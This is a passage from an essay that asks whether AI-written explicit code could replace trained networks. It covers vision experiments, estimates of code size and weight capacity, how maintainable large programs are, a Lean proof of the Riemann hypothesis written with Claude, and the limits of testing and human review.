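Ok and Lee's result with a table is more informative. A table over groups of similar small image patches scored 29.7% when the model wrote its contents and 58.7% when they came from training. Learning nearly doubled the accuracy even in an explicit format, so most of what the written table lacked was knowledge that the model couldn't supply. The remaining gap of more than 20 points between the trained table and Ahmed's networks probably has more to do with the format, though the systems also differ in other ways.

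This is consistent with the flower prototype, where trained networks had to detect even the petals. It also supports Weng's remark that it is hard to imagine pure Python solving ImageNet, which is a much harder test than CIFAR-10 because it has larger pictures and, in its usual version, 1,000 categories.

A language model can write some parts of a visual system. Mehta and colleagues asked agents for image features that predict activity in people's visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what we see. After 600 rounds, the agents had produced an 865-line program with 14 kinds of calculation, such as detecting edges at different angles and measuring colour contrast and the curvature of outlines. A statistical procedure learned from brain recordings how much each of nearly 10,000 features should count. The program predicted brain activity better than seven older sets of readable features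 did, but most of the improvement came in the first nine rounds, when the agents rebuilt a standard textbook model of early vision.

The model could write down how to find edges and curves, which vision scientists have described for decades. It is much harder to specify which combinations of edges and curves make a frog, and in what proportions, and that information isn't in any textbook.

### What can be authored

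The studies suggest that an AI can write knowledge into weights by hand if that knowledge already exists as a procedure or a sentence. Procedures work best: Euclid's method, the rule for Nim and the rules of an unpublished game all still work when translated into weights, though Python usually suits them better. Sentences work fairly well when a question needs only one of them. Knowledge made up of thousands of small judgements about how much each clue should count has so far had to come from training, whether it ends up in a network or a table.

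Editing an existing network gives the same impression. In the original post, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Qwen already had the ability but had been getting stuck in loops until it ran out of space, and the edit stopped many of these loops. Gemma 3 270M rarely gets stuck, and Astra's edits raised its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Kundu found the same contrast with Claude Opus 5.5.

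These results are more favourable to Segerie and Gédéon's choice of readable code than to having a language model write all of it. They don't suggest that readable code is worse than a network at holding knowledge a model can state. But a language model can't state most of the knowledge needed to recognise a photograph, so code written entirely by one would leave that knowledge out.

However, these experiments forbid fitting numbers to data, which is a stricter rule than a builder of plain-coded systems needs. Stockfish's programmers fitted numbers to data for years, and Codex did so when it fitted statistical models to recorded movements. A system could still be explicit if an AI wrote its code and filled its tables from examples. The trained patch table suggests that such a system would do considerably better at vision than one written entirely from knowledge the model can express in words.

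## How large the code would be, and whether it could be maintained

A program that stored its knowledge in explicit rules and tables could become enormous, and people would have to maintain it. Segerie and Gédéon expect a general system to be no larger than software that already exists. They reason that a person who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, the size they give for macOS.

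### Ten million concepts

Twenty years contain about 10.5 million minutes, so this estimate includes time spent asleep. Counting only 16 waking hours a day would lower the total to about 7 million concepts. But the estimate also leaves out whatever a newborn's brain can already do, and a program has to start without it.

The code for a concept could be much shorter or longer than ten lines. "White has two bishops" takes one line, while Viola and Jones's face detector makes more than 6,000 comparisons to recognise one kind of object. If 1% of the 10 million concepts needed 6,000 lines each, those alone would take 600 million lines.

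The weakest assumption is that concepts are independent, so ten lines of code for each would be enough. A household robot might have correct code for "glass", "full" and "laptop" and still carry a full glass over an open laptop. Ten million concepts form about 50 trillion pairs. If one pair in a million needed ten more lines, that would add 500 million lines.

A general rule, such as keeping liquids away from electronics, covers many pairs at once. Stockfish became much stronger while its code stayed about the same length, so general rules can achieve a lot in a narrow subject. Nobody knows how much of everyday life they can cover, and the estimate of 100 million lines depends on that. Size doesn't guarantee generality either, since Cyc reached about 30 million assertions without becoming general.

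### An estimate from GPT-2's weights

Another approach is to estimate how much information a network's weights can store, then work out how much code would contain the same amount. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for GPT-2, so the rough one below is new.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks with almost the same design as GPT-2 on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a date of birth, a city of birth, a university, a subject and an employer, which a program picked at random. There are 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, so one person's details amount to

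log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits

The networks stored about 2 bits per weight, so these details took up roughly 24 weights per person. But the networks had to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times to store that much. Networks trained on each fact 100 times stored only 1 bit per weight.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of tokens instead. No part of such a sequence helps a network predict the rest, so the network can only do better than chance by memorizing it. They increased the amount of data until the networks could memorize no more, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight.

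*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes such measurements as 2 to 4 bits per weight, but the figure depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight for another family of transformers. Applying any of these figures to GPT-2 is also a large extrapolation, because the largest network that Morris and colleagues filled with random sequences had 6.9 million weights, and GPT-2 has more than 200 times as many.

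To convert bits into lines, we need to know how much information a typical line of code contains, which we can roughly estimate by compressing code. In early 2020 the source code of the Linux operating system kernel had about 28 million lines and compressed to a little over 100 megabytes, or about 4 bytes per line. A better compressor would lower that figure and raise the estimates below.

| Bits per weight | Capacity of GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights | Equivalent lines of code |
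|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 150 megabytes | 38 million |
| 1 | 188 megabytes | 47 million |
| 2 | 375 megabytes | 94 million |
| 3.6 | 675 megabytes | 169 million |

At the usual range of 2 to 3.6 bits, a plain-coded GPT-2 would have 94 to 169 million lines. That is 5% to 8% of the size of Google's codebase, which Google engineers Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg put at about two billion lines in January 2015. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that Google's code took 600,000 person-years. At the same rate, a plain-coded GPT-2 would take 28,000 to 51,000 person-years, less than 3% of the AI labour in Steinhardt's forecast.

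This estimate may be too high, because GPT-2 probably didn't fill its weights with useful knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, networks that saw the useful material 100 times stored only a twentieth as much of it as they did without the junk. The estimate could also be too low, because it is based only on the number of bits, not on whether anyone can read the result. If networks rely on superposition, a version with separate features may need more space.

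Even so, the estimate casts doubt on Segerie and Gédéon's figure of 100 million lines for everything a person knows, because GPT-2 alone might need about that many. A model with a trillion weights, at 2 bits each, would correspond to about 62 billion lines, or 31 of Google's codebases. Writing that much code at Google's rate would take ten times the labour in the forecast.

### Facts and skills

Much of this information could be stored as data instead of code. Each of the invented biographies fits in one database row, where anyone can look it up or correct it, and a program needs only a few lines to search millions of rows. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is under 2 gigabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites another estimate, that a network would need about a trillion weights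 to memorise every fact in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia's fact boxes. A plain-coded system could use Wikidata directly, because its facts are already stored explicitly.

Skills are harder to store this way. A one-line rule for addition can replace an endless table of sums, but nobody has such a rule for recognizing palm trees. Skills also require working out which facts matter in a new situation, and Claude's table of science facts was inadequate for that.

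Nobody knows how GPT-2's weights divide between facts and skills. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on real text memorise particular passages until they reach capacity, then start replacing them with general patterns. GPT-2's training text was far larger than its capacity, so much of what it stores may be general patterns, and only those would need code.

### Coupling complexity

The number of lines is a poor measure of how hard a program is to change. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng proposes measuring coupling complexity instead, which is the number of interdependent states, rules, tests, feedback signals and past decisions someone must consider in a single edit. Weng argues that an 80-line program in which every line affects every other may be harder to maintain than a 500-line program with clear modules and good tests.

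Suppose a program has 100 rules. If any rule can affect any other, a programmer who changes one has to check the other 99. If the rules are split into ten modules of ten, and modules affect one another only through their final results, the programmer has to check nine rules and nine connections to other modules. Tests reduce the work further, because the programmer can run them instead of thinking through every case.

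In Weng's account, expert systems failed because people couldn't keep up with this checking. A programmer would add a rule to fix one case, break another, and then add an exception. After enough of these, nobody dared to delete anything. Weng compares maintaining such a system by hand to spinning thread before the Industrial Revolution, and thinks coding agents can speed up this work as machines sped up spinning.

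There is also a limit to how complex a system agents can maintain, which depends on how capable the model is, how much text it can consider at once and how good its notes and tools are. Weng wants agents to alternate between adding fixes and compressing old fixes into simpler rules, because a system that only grows will eventually become too complex for any agent. Segerie and Gédéon had a similar idea for their flower recogniser's chart, which Claude could reorganise after every so many pictures. Weng presents these ideas as working hypotheses, and the programs in the Atari and walking experiments were far too small to test them at the scale of millions of lines.

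### Seventeen million lines, then 76,000

A much larger test came from mathematics in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. After about six weeks of work, the proof had some 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Mathlib, the library of mathematics built by Lean's users, has nearly two million lines, according to Lean's website.

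Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge called the code "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one file contained any comments, and that the final argument made up 6.6% of the proof, while the rest built up the mathematics it relied on. Volunteers tried to shrink the proof by automatically deleting everything the main theorems didn't use. That removed at most 8% of the code, and they never got the shortened version to compile.

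Five days after the proof appeared, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewritten versions, with all the code written by Claude. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the version meant to be readable has about 300,000 lines and the compact one 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines. The compact version proves the same results as the original in less than a two-hundredth of the length.

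Sernau described the method only briefly. It involved replacing defined terms with their full definitions, simplifying the resulting long, flat proof, and then packing it into definitions again. This made it possible to simplify across module boundaries, though some parts needed completely new arguments. So the boundaries that make each edit easier can also hide repetition, and removing it may mean taking the whole structure apart. Weng doesn't mention this drawback of modules.

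AI systems can therefore write a very large explicit work and then condense it drastically, an ability expert systems lacked. But in this case the AI systems had a perfect way to check their work. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole original proof in just over three minutes on a large computer. Claude could try any simplification because a faulty one would fail the check. People still had to confirm that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. But that statement is two lines long, and experts had already vetted it.

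### When there is no checker

A two-line statement can't define what a household robot should do. Segerie and Gédéon's plan uses tests, model reviews, simulations and human audits, all of which can miss a fault that a proof checker would catch.

Tests cover only the cases that a person or model thought of. Segerie and Gédéon mention a program that should reach a coin but learns to go right instead. If the coin is on the right in every test, the program still passes. They expect a language model that explains the code to expose the wrong rule, and it may well do so, because the rule would be readable in the code. This is an advantage over a network, but it gets harder to use when the rule is spread over thousands of lines.

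Thorough testing would also be a huge job. At SQLite's ratio of 590 lines of tests for each line of code, a program of 100 million lines would need 59 billion lines of tests. Segerie and Gédéon want language models to write the tests and other models to look for gaps in them, but models with similar training may miss the same gaps.

Matching GPT-2 is easier in this respect because a program can score every edit by how well the new version predicts unseen text. But that score is an average, so an edit that slightly improves predictions for a common type of sentence can pass even if it ruins them for thousands of rare types. A drastic rewrite like Sernau's would be risky if the average score were the only check.

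### Open to inspection, understood by nobody

Anyone can download the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and read any line of it. But ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying after the announcement that no human understood the proof yet. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't understand every argument in it either.

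People are coming to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but more slowly than it was produced. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Two fuller accounts are 1,155 and 1,687 pages long. AI did much of the work on both, and no person has independently reviewed either in full.

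Mathematicians can trust the proof without understanding it, because the checkers have accepted it. A plain-coded AI system would have no such checker, so much of the assurance would have to come from people understanding the code. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, to read 100 million lines. A large company could pay many reviewers to share the work, but no single person would have read the whole program.

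Defenders of plain code can point out that nobody has read all of macOS. Engineers can find and fix most faults if they understand the module they work on and what the neighbouring modules are supposed to do. Segerie and Gédéon's replaceable petal detector is a small example of such a module. Nobody can currently divide GPT-2 into modules like this, so even a program that no one person fully understands would be easier to inspect than a network.

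But some faults appear only when modules are combined. In a program that scores CVs, one module might measure gaps in employment correctly, and another might give lower scores for gaps because they predict shorter stays in a job. Neither module uses sex as an input, and each could pass review separately, yet together they would mark down many women who had taken time off to raise children. A reviewer would have to test the modules together, or already suspect the connection, to find this fault.

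Reviewing modules one at a time works best when each module's stated job covers everything the rest of the program relies on. This is always true in a Lean proof, because later steps can use only a theorem's statement. A description like "detects petals" is much looser, which became clear when part of the flower recogniser learned the wrong task.
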